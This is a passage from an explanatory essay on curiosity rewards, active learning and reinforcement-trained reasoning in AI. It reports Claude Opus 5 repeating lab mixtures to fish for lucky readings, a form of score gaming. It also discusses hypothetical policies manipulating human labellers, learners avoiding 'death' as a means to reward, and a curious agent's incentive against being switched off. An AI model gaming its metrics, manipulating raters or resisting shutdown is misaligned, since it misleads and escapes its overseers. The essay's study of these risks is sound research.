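Active learners can also choose which questions to ask people. Houlsby and colleagues extended their formula to choose pairs of items for a person to compare. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses the same principle to learn how a decision-maker weighs competing objectives, by asking them to compare the pair expected to reveal the most.

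People are a less dependable source of answers than an archive. Settles describes an early experiment in which a network generated images of handwritten characters for people to label, but many contained no recognisable symbol. Gwern notes that people who rate language models' answers are easily fooled by fluent but wrong text. The way a system asks its questions might also affect the answers, and a reward could then favour questions that produce convenient answers.

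For example, suppose a model chooses posts for a moderator to label as abusive or acceptable. The moderator is equally likely to give a borderline post either label, so the model's expected loss is 0.69. Now suppose a borderline post looks mild right after a vicious one, so the moderator accepts it 90% of the time. A model that has learned this pattern has an expected loss of 0.33. If the reward is accuracy on the labels it requests, a trained policy could earn more by showing a vicious post before every borderline one. It would earn even more by choosing posts whose labels it already predicts with 99% confidence, where the expected loss is 0.06.

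Both tricks score zero on the information-gain formula if every version of the model makes the same prediction. A trained policy would also gain much less from them if its reward depended on accuracy on posts that other moderators had labelled beforehand.

Over many rounds, a policy could also gain by getting the moderator used to a simple, predictable rule. Gwern attributes a broader version of this worry to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that a question-answering system might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or simplify the world so that questions about it become easier. Neither preference-learning paper trains a policy this way, so for now these are possible incentives rather than observed behaviour.

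### When the answers come from experiments

King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that science suits AI partly because "nature is honest". Experiments can be noisy or hard to interpret, but the physical world isn't trying to deceive anyone. King led the development of Adam, a robot that chose and ran experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes. Settles reports that materials cost a third as much with this approach as with always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as with choosing experiments at random.

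A successor robot, Eve, searched for drugs and became a model for today's *self-driving laboratories*, in which each round of results determines the next experiments. A news release from Chalmers University of Technology, *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (September 2026), announced that researchers had added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, which now proposes and evaluates its own yeast experiments.

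*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a formula for choosing the next experiment in such a laboratory:

expected usefulness of the result + *η* × information gained − *λ* × cost − *κ* × risk

The Greek letters are weights that the designers set. Unlike a pure information-gain rule, the formula has a usefulness term, which gives it an explicit goal for the world outside the model. For example, a laboratory looking for a strong alloy will prefer experiments likely to produce one. The risk term covers only the hazards that somebody thought to include.

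A language model can replace the formula altogether. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, compared the two approaches on a simple task. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water, trying to match a target's light absorption at three wavelengths. In each run, either a standard acquisition function or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose 48 mixtures, one at a time. The language model could write and run code, but the prompt didn't tell it that the task involved colour. The experiments needed to match each target were:

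| Target | Acquisition function | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The language model, Claude, won every time, but each figure comes from a single run. The acquisition function also began with twelve random mixtures, whereas Claude began with an equal mixture and then each liquid on its own. Claude matched two of the targets before the acquisition function would have started choosing mixtures, so part of its advantage may come from a better start.

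Once Claude concluded that the remaining error was only measurement noise, it began repeating nearly identical mixtures to try for a lucky reading. For the third target, it ran simulations to work out how to exploit luck, though this didn't reduce the error. Repeating a mixture can improve the best single reading even if the mixture itself gets no better. For example, if one reading in ten comes out unusually close by chance, ten repeats have a 65% chance of producing at least one such reading.

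This is a small example of a system choosing data to improve its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. It doesn't show that Claude had a lasting goal of its own, because the objective came from the prompt and the experiment didn't train the model. Scoring each mixture by the average of several readings would remove most of the benefit of a lucky reading.

Control experiments can reveal other misleading successes. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Google system that designs molecules and tests them with a laboratory robot. At one point the system appeared to have found a better molecule for recognising the protein myoglobin, but controls showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still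 check its plans and supervise the robot.

Laboratories can also limit what an agent may do. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose measurements and interpret the results within limits set by people, but required authorisation for any operation that changed the state of the laboratory. The agent's ranking of chemical oxidants matched one from a conventional script. Such limits protect equipment and materials from a bad choice, but they wouldn't have prevented Claude's search for lucky readings, because every mixture Claude requested was within the rules.

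## What does a reward for curiosity train a system to do?

Most of the active learners picked their questions with fixed formulas that looked one answer ahead. A curiosity reward uses quantities similar to those in the formulas to train a policy. It is an *intrinsic reward*, which the training code computes from the learner's own state, such as its surprise or progress, and not from a task. Because training can also count rewards for surprises many steps later, the policy may learn to pass through familiar situations to reach something new.

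### Turning a predictor's error into a reward

Developers use curiosity mainly when a task gives a learner too little feedback. In one maze built from the video game *Doom*, the learner gets a single point for reaching a goal 270 steps from its starting place. Random wandering almost never gets there, so a policy gradient has no success to reinforce. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, added a reward at every step for whatever the learner failed to predict:

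reward = (*η*/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The features are a list of numbers that a network extracts from the screen image. A *forward model* predicts the next image's features from the current ones and the learner's action. The double bars stand for the distance between this prediction and the next image's actual features, and *η* scales the reward.

Gradient descent adjusts the forward model to lower its prediction error, while a policy gradient adjusts the policy to raise that same error, which is its reward, by going where the forward model still predicts badly. Once the forward model has learned a room, little reward is left there, and the policy gets more by going elsewhere.

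Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep the learner from spending time on unpredictable things that don't matter, such as leaves moving in a breeze. They therefore trained the features on a separate task, inferring from two successive images which action the learner had taken. Leaves don't help with that task, so training doesn't push the network to represent them.

In the maze, learners with the curiosity reward reached the goal every time, and learners without it never did. From a start 350 steps away, learners with the curiosity reward succeeded in about two-thirds of runs. Pathak and colleagues also trained a learner on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. It never crossed the pit, so it never received any reward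 for what lay on the other side.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained learners with curiosity as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The curious learners scored more points than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features used to represent the screen, although they were not trained on points. When curious learners controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

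Curiosity probably led to high scores only because game designers put new things where players make progress. In a few games, seeking new things didn't lead to a high score, and a curious learner could do worse than random play.

The learners also avoided dying, although nobody had rewarded them for it. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so a death was just another event that returned the learner to the start. A learner has seen the start most often and predicts it best, so dying leads to many steps of low reward. This is a simple, clear case of a system learning to preserve itself as a means to something else, and the reward came entirely from prediction error. The behavior also depended on the horizon, since a learner scored only on its next surprise would not be trained to avoid the predictable steps after it.

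### A random puzzle for every screen

Another way to measure novelty is to give the predictor a pointless puzzle. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a *target* network whose parameters are random and never change. A second network learns to imitate the target's output on the screens that the learner visits. The reward for reaching a screen *x* is the imitation error:

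reward = ‖imitation(*x*) − target(*x*)‖²

The target's output has no meaning in itself, but the imitator matches it only on screens like those it has trained on. A large error therefore means the screen is unfamiliar.

The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Learners given only the curiosity reward found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. They explored more when a "game over" did not cut off their future curiosity reward. If it does, a learner can lose all of that reward by attempting a risky jump towards a secret room, so it becomes too cautious. Lengthening the horizon of the curiosity reward from roughly 100 steps to 1,000 also increased the number of rooms found, although it lowered scores when learners also received the game's own rewards.

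With both kinds of reward, the average scores on six difficult games were:

| Game | Random-network curiosity | Next-screen curiosity | No curiosity | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
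| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

The result for *Montezuma's Revenge* was a record at the time, and the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) later attached several curiosity rewards to the same learning algorithm and found that an older one, based on estimating how often the learner had visited similar screens, matched the newer ones. Its version of random network distillation left out some of the original's other techniques, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that the choice of curiosity reward mattered less than the scores implied. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies random network distillation by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution to make the rewards more consistent.

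Random-network curiosity produced fairly shallow planning. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must save two keys for the last two doors, which means leaving easier doors shut and giving up the points for opening them. The learner rarely did this. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the learner's experience, which keeps the reward for them high.

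### The noisy television

A well-known weakness of rewarding prediction error is that a learner can keep earning reward from things that stay unpredictable however long it studies them. The standard example is a television showing static.

Suppose a learner can watch one of two channels. The first shows a new coin flip every second. The best forecast is 50%, and its squared error is 0.25 on every flip, for ever. The second shows a fixed but complicated pattern of heads and tails. The learner starts with an error of 0.25 there too, and say that each hour of watching halves it. *Progress* in the table is the amount by which the error falls during the hour:

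| Hour of watching | Coin: error | Pattern: error at start of hour | Coin: progress | Pattern: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0313 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0002 |

A learner rewarded each hour with its error at the start of that hour would get 2.5 from ten hours of coin flips and only about 0.5 from the pattern, so it would watch the coin indefinitely. A learner rewarded for progress would get nothing from the coin and a total approaching 0.25 from the pattern, and would then have no reason to stay with either. If it began with a bad forecast for the coin, such as a 90% chance of heads, it would also make some progress there as its error fell from 0.41 to 0.25, but none after that.

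Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, first rewarded prediction error and switched to progress the following year for this reason. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines the reward as

*r*(*t*+1) = *C*(*p*ₜ, *h*) − *C*(*p*ₜ₊₁, *h*)

where *h* is everything the learner has observed up to time *t*+1, *p*ₜ and *p*ₜ₊₁ are its predictor before and after an update, and *C* is the number of bits needed to record *h* with that predictor's help. The formula tests both predictors on the same history. If it compared yesterday's error on one channel with today's error on another, a learner could earn a reward by switching from the coin to a blank screen.

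Whether something counts as noise depends on the learner. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which look random to any simple statistical predictor, but a learner that could discover the short program that generates the digits would make enormous progress on them.

Measuring progress in prediction strictly takes a lot of computation, because it requires running two predictors over the whole history at every update. Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to do this in 2017, which is partly why they rewarded prediction error instead and tried to filter out the noise with well-chosen features. With this filter, the learner still reached the goal every time when they replaced 40% of its view with white noise, while a version that predicted raw pixels struggled.

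Features trained to identify the learner's actions are a weaker filter against noise that the learner controls. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze, along with an action that changed it to a random channel. The features had to represent the channel, because changing it was one of the actions. Learning slowed drastically, though some learners eventually reached the goal consistently.

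In the *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments, the game repeated the player's previous action at random, a common precaution against memorised solutions. This unintentionally created the same problem as a noisy television, because a learner at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. The learner rewarded for mispredicting the next screen kept moving back and forth between two rooms, which largely explains its score of 400. Random network distillation avoids this trap because the answer it has to predict is fixed for each screen. It may be more vulnerable to a device that keeps producing new screens, since each one gives it something new to predict.

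### Would a system that avoids surprise sit in a dark room?

Reversing the sign of the reward creates the opposite problem. A system that chose its actions to make its observations as predictable as possible could find a dark, silent room and stay there. Training on an archive can't produce this behaviour, because the forecasts don't affect the data. It becomes possible when a system acts and training rewards actions that lead to low surprise. A reward for learning progress gives the system no reason to stay in the dark, because it soon has nothing left to learn there, and Schmidhuber treats darkness and static as equally boring.

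Active inference needs a different answer, because it describes animals as minimising surprise. Its answer is that what counts is surprise under the animal's goal distribution, as with the cold animal that moves somewhere warm. Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, give the quantity that such an agent minimises, its *expected free energy*, as approximately

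*G* = −E[ln *p̃*(*o*)] − E[information gained about the world] − randomness of the actions

Here *o* is a future observation, E is the average over what the agent expects to observe, and *p̃* is the goal distribution, which the paper calls the *preferred prior*.

Suppose an animal's preferred prior assigns 95% probability to being fed and 5% to being hungry. If it stays in the dark room, it has a 90% chance of being hungry, and the first term is 2.70. If it goes out to forage, the chance of hunger falls to 20% and the first term falls to 0.64, so the animal goes out. The information term also favors going out, as long as there is something to learn there.

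The usual objection is that this answer puts the preferences in by hand and calls them predictions. A starving animal has every reason to predict hunger, and only the preferred prior makes hunger "surprising". *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Karl Friston, who originated the theory, openly describes the preferences as desire-like states, entered as the logarithms of prior probabilities instead of as rewards. The difference is small in practice, because a designer can convert a reward *R* into a preferred prior *p̃* proportional to e^*R*, which makes −ln *p̃* equal to −*R* plus a constant. With a preferred prior concentrated on darkness and silence, the same formula would keep the agent in the room.

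The objection seems right, although it matters more for artificial agents than for animals. Evolution can supply an animal's preferences, but a designer has to supply an artificial agent's, so the theory doesn't show how a goal could come from prediction alone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred prior is usually fixed in advance, so removing external rewards doesn't mean the agent has generated its own goals. They instead try having the agent learn part of the prior from experience. Their simulated infant learns what its body normally feels and looks like. When a sticker appears on its left arm, the infant reaches for the sticker with its right hand because it doesn't match what the infant is used to. Nobody specified this preference in detail, but it is a preference for the familiar, so an agent that had always lived in a dark room would presumably learn to prefer dark rooms.

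A policy can also become monotonous when its objective is meant to reward variety. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) trained small networks to predict four signals while their own actions shifted one of them. One predictor received the action as an input and another didn't. Ye calls the first predictor's advantage *agency gain*, which measures how much knowing the system's action improves prediction.

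When Ye trained the policy directly to increase agency gain, the policy settled on a nearly constant action. The uninformed predictor could easily learn this action, so the informed predictor's advantage fell to about zero. The advantage was 84% when the system instead compared four candidate actions at every step and took the one on which the two predictors disagreed most. Both results held over five runs.

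The locked policy is a failure of optimisation rather than a system exploiting its reward, since it did badly on the measure that training was supposed to increase. The result comes from one researcher's study of networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters, and it may not carry over to anything larger. Ye also checked how much worse the informed predictor did when it lost access to the action. On this check alone, a second locked policy, trained to make the predictors disagree, would have looked better than the policy that worked. It scored about 141 against 17, but only because the predictor had come to rely on the constant.

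### Agents that seek only knowledge

Beyond the experiments, theorists have described what an ideal curious agent would do. They start from AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Laurent Orseau replaced AIXI's reward with knowledge to create a *knowledge-seeking agent*. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), one attraction is that this agent doesn't depend on an arbitrary reward signal, because knowledge is an objective quantity once somebody has chosen the possible environments and their prior probabilities.

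There are two main kinds of curious agent. The *entropy-seeking* agent maximises the unpredictability of its observations, and the *information-seeking* agent maximises the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in. The noisy television traps only the entropy-seeking agent, because pure noise scores zero under the information-seeking agent's objective. That objective is the same quantity as the active learners' acquisition function.

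Knowledge-seeking agents plan whole sequences of actions, whereas the active learners mostly chose one question at a time. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that in deterministic computable environments both agents eventually act optimally by their own standards, and that the information-seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that neither agent has to trade exploration against collecting reward, because they only explore.

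These agents are goal-directed in a strong sense, even though their goal refers only to their own beliefs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats them as special cases of agents with general utility functions. An information-seeker's total reward is limited by how much there is to learn. If it begins with 1,024 equally likely environments, its expected total reward is at most ln 1,024, or about 6.9. Until it has learned everything it can, being switched off would deprive it of the remaining reward, and its objective does not count the damage its experiments do.

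### Exploration that nobody can undo

Schmidhuber's paper explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat", meaning that exploration might do the learner irreversible harm. Much reinforcement learning research excludes this possibility by assuming that environments are *ergodic*, meaning that a learner can return to any state from any other. Games roughly satisfy this assumption because a player who dies can start again. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without it.

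Their theorem concerns agents that are *strongly asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every computable environment, the expected future reward of the agent's policy approaches the best achievable from its current position, with probability 1. This requirement is modest in that an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it if it does as well as possible from inside the trap.

The theorem also needs an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", which is that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Given these assumptions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. The agent will therefore end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary powers in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself,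 so an agent that can't has lost most of its abilities.

The proof has two steps:

1. The agent has to try everything, over and over. Suppose it has tried some plan *n* times and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far but gives maximal reward for ever after attempt *n* + 1. An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable environment must do well in that one too, so it can't give up on the plan.
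2. Repeated risks add up. If the plan destroys the agent with a probability of at least *ε* each time, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test the idea by jumping.

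The result applies to fewer systems than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't establish how soon destruction comes, and no deployed system has a guarantee covering every computable environment. AIXI doesn't have one either, and it can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. A second gives nothing at first and may begin to give 1 at some unknown time, or never. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so it is worthwhile. After a failed attempt at step 100, another try has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent stays with the first action. It may miss a higher reward by doing so, but it survives. A curious system can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by leaving some things permanently unexplored.

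So the theorem rules out thorough exploration without outside knowledge of what is dangerous. It doesn't rule out milder curiosity, but the game experiments give some cause for concern about that too. Learners explored best when the only penalty for dying was the time it took to play again, and random-network curiosity drew one learner towards lasers and skulls. They avoided dying because it was boring. Training of this kind gives a system no reason to avoid an irreversible accident that it finds interesting.

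Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated world with traps, it did better than both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor has to avoid the dangers in question but needn't be especially good at the task.

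### Curiosity in systems built on language

A curiosity reward is easy to compute for a language model, because training already measures the model's surprise at every token. But a model that can run code can also create its own "noisy television", an endless source of unpredictable output. Suppose developers rewarded a model for its surprise at the output of its own programs. A one-line program that prints random digits would give it a reward of ln 10, about 2.3, for every digit, without limit. A reward for progress in prediction would give it nothing for the same digits once it had learned that all ten are equally likely.

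*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes building agents around a progress reward of this kind. The reward is how much an update to the agent's predictor lowers its total surprise over the stretch of observations after the update. The agent handles everything as tokens and spends a limited budget on reading observations, acting, and private deliberation in text-like form. It has to learn when reading another observation is worth more than deliberating further. The paper sets out hypotheses and planned tests but reports no experiments.

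An agent rewarded for curiosity can only make progress on patterns that it can sense, model and influence. Csaky hypothesizes that if it can also improve its own sensors, memory or means of acting, it will invest in whichever is holding back its learning most, until the gains no longer justify the resources used. Csaky presents this as an advantage, since people would get more capable tools, but it is also a route from a reward for better prediction to the gathering of resources and influence. Csaky's formula limits this investment by the observation, energy, computation and memory it requires, and has no separate term for harm to anyone else.

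## Is choosing what to attend to or think about a kind of action?

Csaky's proposed agent has to decide when to stop reading and think instead. This choice needn't change anything outside the agent, unlike a recommender's choice of article or a robot's choice of experiment. Neural networks have made such choices for years, first about which part of an image to look at and later about which words to write before giving an answer. Only some of these choices need a reward to train them.

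### Soft and hard attention

Suppose a network writes captions for photographs. It turns each region of the image into a list of numbers, with *a*₁ for the first region, *a*₂ for the second, and so on. Before each word, it computes a weight for every region, *α*₁, *α*₂, …, and these weights add up to one. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of using the weights.

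In *soft attention*, the network blends all the regions into a weighted sum, *α*₁*a*₁ + *α*₂*a*₂ + …. A small change in one region's weight slightly changes the blend and the probabilities the network assigns to the next word. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the parameters that produce the weights to reduce the prediction loss. Transformers use soft attention, so the lowest of Gwern's levels of choice usually involves no reward.

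In *hard attention*, the network picks a single region, using the weights as probabilities, and sees only that region. Raising a region's probability from 60% to 61% usually doesn't change the pick, so the loss doesn't change either. *Survey on the attention based RNN model and its applications* (2016) explains that the gradient through a discrete pick is zero. The weather service had the same difficulty with its ten stations, since it learned the result only for the one it read. *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) points out a practical advantage of hard attention, which is that it doesn't have to examine every location in the image, as soft attention does.

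### How a reward trains a glance

Let π(*l*) be the probability that the network looks at location *l*, and let *R*(*l*) be the reward that follows. The expected reward is

*J* = Σ π(*l*) *R*(*l*).

Training needs the gradient of *J*, written ∇*J*. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this is

∇*J* = Σ π(*l*) *R*(*l*) ∇log π(*l*),

which is the average of *R* ∇log π over the network's own picks. The training code can therefore estimate it by letting the network look somewhere and recording the reward, without knowing what the other locations would have earned. It can also subtract a *baseline b*, usually an estimate of the average reward. The probabilities always add up to one, so ∇log π averages zero and the baseline makes no difference on average, but it makes single updates less erratic. The result is the REINFORCE update:

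change in parameters = step size × (*R* − *b*) × ∇log π(*l*)

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) used this update to train a network that identifies handwritten digits from a few small glimpses. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

A version with two locations shows the arithmetic. Suppose the digit is in the top half of the image and the network can look at only one half. If it looks at the top, it names the digit correctly 90% of the time. If it looks at the bottom, it has to guess, and is right 10% of the time. A single parameter *θ* sets the probability of looking at the top through the same S-shaped function as in the rain forecaster. It starts at zero, which gives 50%, so the average reward is 0.5 and that is the baseline. The gradient of log π with respect to *θ* is +0.5 for looking at the top and −0.5 for looking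 at the bottom. With a step size of 0.4, four things can happen:

| Where it looks | Answer | How often | *R* − *b* | Change in *θ* | New chance of looking at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Correct | 45% | +0.5 | +0.1 | 52.5% |
| Top | Wrong | 5% | −0.5 | −0.1 | 47.5% |
| Bottom | Correct | 5% | +0.5 | −0.1 | 47.5% |
| Bottom | Wrong | 45% | −0.5 | +0.1 | 52.5% |

One update in ten goes the wrong way, because of a lucky guess or an unlucky mistake. The average change is +0.08, exactly what the true gradient would give.

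Mnih and colleagues train the same network in two ways at once. They train the classifier with the ordinary prediction loss, since they know the correct digit for every training image, and use REINFORCE for the part that chooses where to look, since they don't know the best location. With six glimpses, the network misread 1.29% of digits in a standard test, about the same as a simple network that saw the whole image (1.35%). A single random glimpse gave an error of 43%, but that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing where to look from the benefit of seeing more.

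Mnih and colleagues describe their network as a "goal-directed agent", and it is one to some degree, since the accuracy of its final answer explains where it looks. But it looks ahead over only a handful of glimpses, and none of them can change the digit it is trying to identify.

In the captioning network, the reward for a sequence of glances is the log-probability that the network then gives to the correct caption, which is the prediction loss with its sign flipped. Xu and colleagues show that REINFORCE here estimates the gradient of a bound on the ordinary prediction objective, and that soft attention approximately optimises the same objective by averaging over the possible glances. So a reward can be just a noisier way of lowering the same loss, without adding a new aim. It is needed here because part of the calculation is a discrete choice.

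### When the choice is a line of thought

Reasoning models are language models that write intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of that text is a discrete choice, like choosing one place to look, and it influences every later token. Developers commonly train these models with an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. If a model attempts a sum eight times and earns a reward of 1 for each of three correct answers and 0 for the rest, the average reward is 0.375. Training then raises the probability of every token in the three correct attempts with a weight of 0.625 (1 minus the average) and lowers the probability of every token in the other five with a weight of 0.375, whether or not that token helped.

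It is slightly odd that reinforcement learning produces thinking at all. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) define a thought as an action that earns no reward and changes only the agent's internal state. They prove that an optimal policy never thinks if later rewards count for less. A policy that thinks for two steps before acting could have acted at once, and with a discount of 0.9 per step it would have earned the full reward instead of 81% of it.

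Thinking appears because policies in training are not optimal. In one example, an agent in a corridor has two internal states. Before training, it walks away from the goal in the first state and towards it in the second. Training first teaches the agent to switch to the second state. Later it learns to walk to the goal directly, and the thinking disappears. A thought is worth having when it leads to a better policy than the one the agent would otherwise follow. The theorem assumes that a policy can store the best action for every situation, which no real network can do, so thinking probably can't disappear from language models in the same way.

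Hanna and Corrado also trained a small transformer in a grid to visit one corner and then the opposite one. Earlier training had taught it to go to the first corner after outputting the symbol A and to the second after outputting B. The symbols had no effect on the grid. With REINFORCE, it learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. When the researchers removed the symbols, it still learned the task, though much more slowly. It had begun to use its own movements as prompts, so that two or three steps down in a row tended to keep it going down. An ordinary action can therefore serve the same function as a thought, which makes it hard to draw a sharp boundary between the two.

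### Rewarding thoughts for predicting the next word

Most reasoning models are rewarded for correctly answering questions with known answers. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same training to next-word prediction. The model makes eight attempts at a chosen position in a stored text, each time writing a chain of thought and then guessing what comes next. A guess gets a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the text that follows and 0 otherwise. A policy gradient then makes the thoughts behind the successful guesses more likely.

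In one example, a passage about the length of a vector breaks off after "go over some". The model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods", recalls how textbooks usually continue, and checks the document's formatting before it chooses a word.

The researchers started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, and used some 4,400 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. They skipped words that a small model found easy to predict. On unseen problems, the percentages of words predicted correctly were:

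| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After reinforcement pre-training, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

The jump from 3% to 45% mostly shows the model learning an unfamiliar task. In a separate check, better instructions alone doubled the original model's low score. Compared with direct prediction, which is a fairer baseline, the gain is three or four points, enough to match a model more than twice the size. The method also takes a lot of compute. The main run required about two million chains of thought, each up to 8,192 tokens long, while ordinary training learns from every word of a passage in a single pass.

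The trained model also did somewhat better on general tests, scoring 71.1% against 68.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On a set of reasoning problems, the original model scored 51%. Ordinary next-word training on the same mathematics text cut that to 11%, while reinforcement pre-training raised it to 56%. The gap between the two methods probably reflects the harm of training a reasoning model on text without reasoning as much as the benefit of the new method.

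The target is still the next word, but a correct guess now scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Suppose the next word is "steps" 60% of the time and "examples" 40%. A model that guesses in those proportions is right 52% of the time, and one that always guesses "steps" is right 60% of the time. The 0-or-1 reward therefore favours always guessing the most likely word, whereas the logarithmic loss favours probabilities that match the actual frequencies. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats the ordinary loss as a special case of a reward for guessing. The average policy-gradient update equals the ordinary one if the reward for a correct guess is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. Replacing 1/*p* with 1 removes the extra reward for correct guesses to which the model gave a low probability.

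### Later versions of the method

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, restored the logarithm. Their reward for a thought is

ln *p*(next word | context, thought) − ln *p̄*(next word | context),

where *p̄* comes from a slightly out-of-date copy of the model that predicts without thinking. If the copy gives "corn" 20% and a thought raises this to 50%, the thought earns 0.92. A thought that lowers it to 10% earns −0.69. On average, the reward equals the reduction in prediction loss.

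The paper presents the out-of-date copy as a precaution against *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing what the designers wanted. But the update compares several thoughts about the same word and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. The copy's prediction is the same for all of them, so it cancels out, and the update still reinforces the least harmful thought even if every thought makes the prediction worse.

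Even so, the method raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with no previous reward training from 30.3% to 36.0% on mathematics and science tests, while ordinary training on the same amount of text raised it to 30.9%. After identical further training, the lead shrank by about half (42.5% against 39.9%). The method also stayed ahead when the researchers gave ordinary training 35 times as much text to equalise the computation.

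The models in *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pass an internal state through the same layers up to four times before predicting a word, instead of writing out thoughts. A policy gradient trains the choice of when to stop, and the prediction loss trains what happens on each pass, with more weight on passes that earn higher rewards. The digit reader's training was divided in the same way. The reward penalises extra passes, more heavily for easy words. On hard words, the larger of two models improved from 34.4% to 37.2% accuracy while its average number of passes fell from 3.5 to 2.3.

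The next step away from plain prediction replaces the exact match with a judgement. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a model write a thought and then a longer continuation, and a second language model judged whether the continuation matched the original closely enough. After further training on mathematics, models that had gone through this stage averaged 38% on difficult reasoning tests, compared with 12% for models that had skipped it. Much of the gain came from an earlier step in which the model imitated a stronger model's thoughts without any reward.

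In another part of the same work, the judge scores continuations for quality, safety and factual accuracy. The original text is no longer the correct answer, because the model can score higher by writing something better. The training loop looks almost the same, but the model is now learning to produce what the judge scores highly.

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) uses a longer horizon and describes a model that keeps a running written account of a situation. Part of the model's reward depends on how much better its prediction at the end of the sequence is when it uses this account instead of the raw history. The model can therefore be rewarded for an early note that improves a prediction many steps later.

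### Thoughts in the brain

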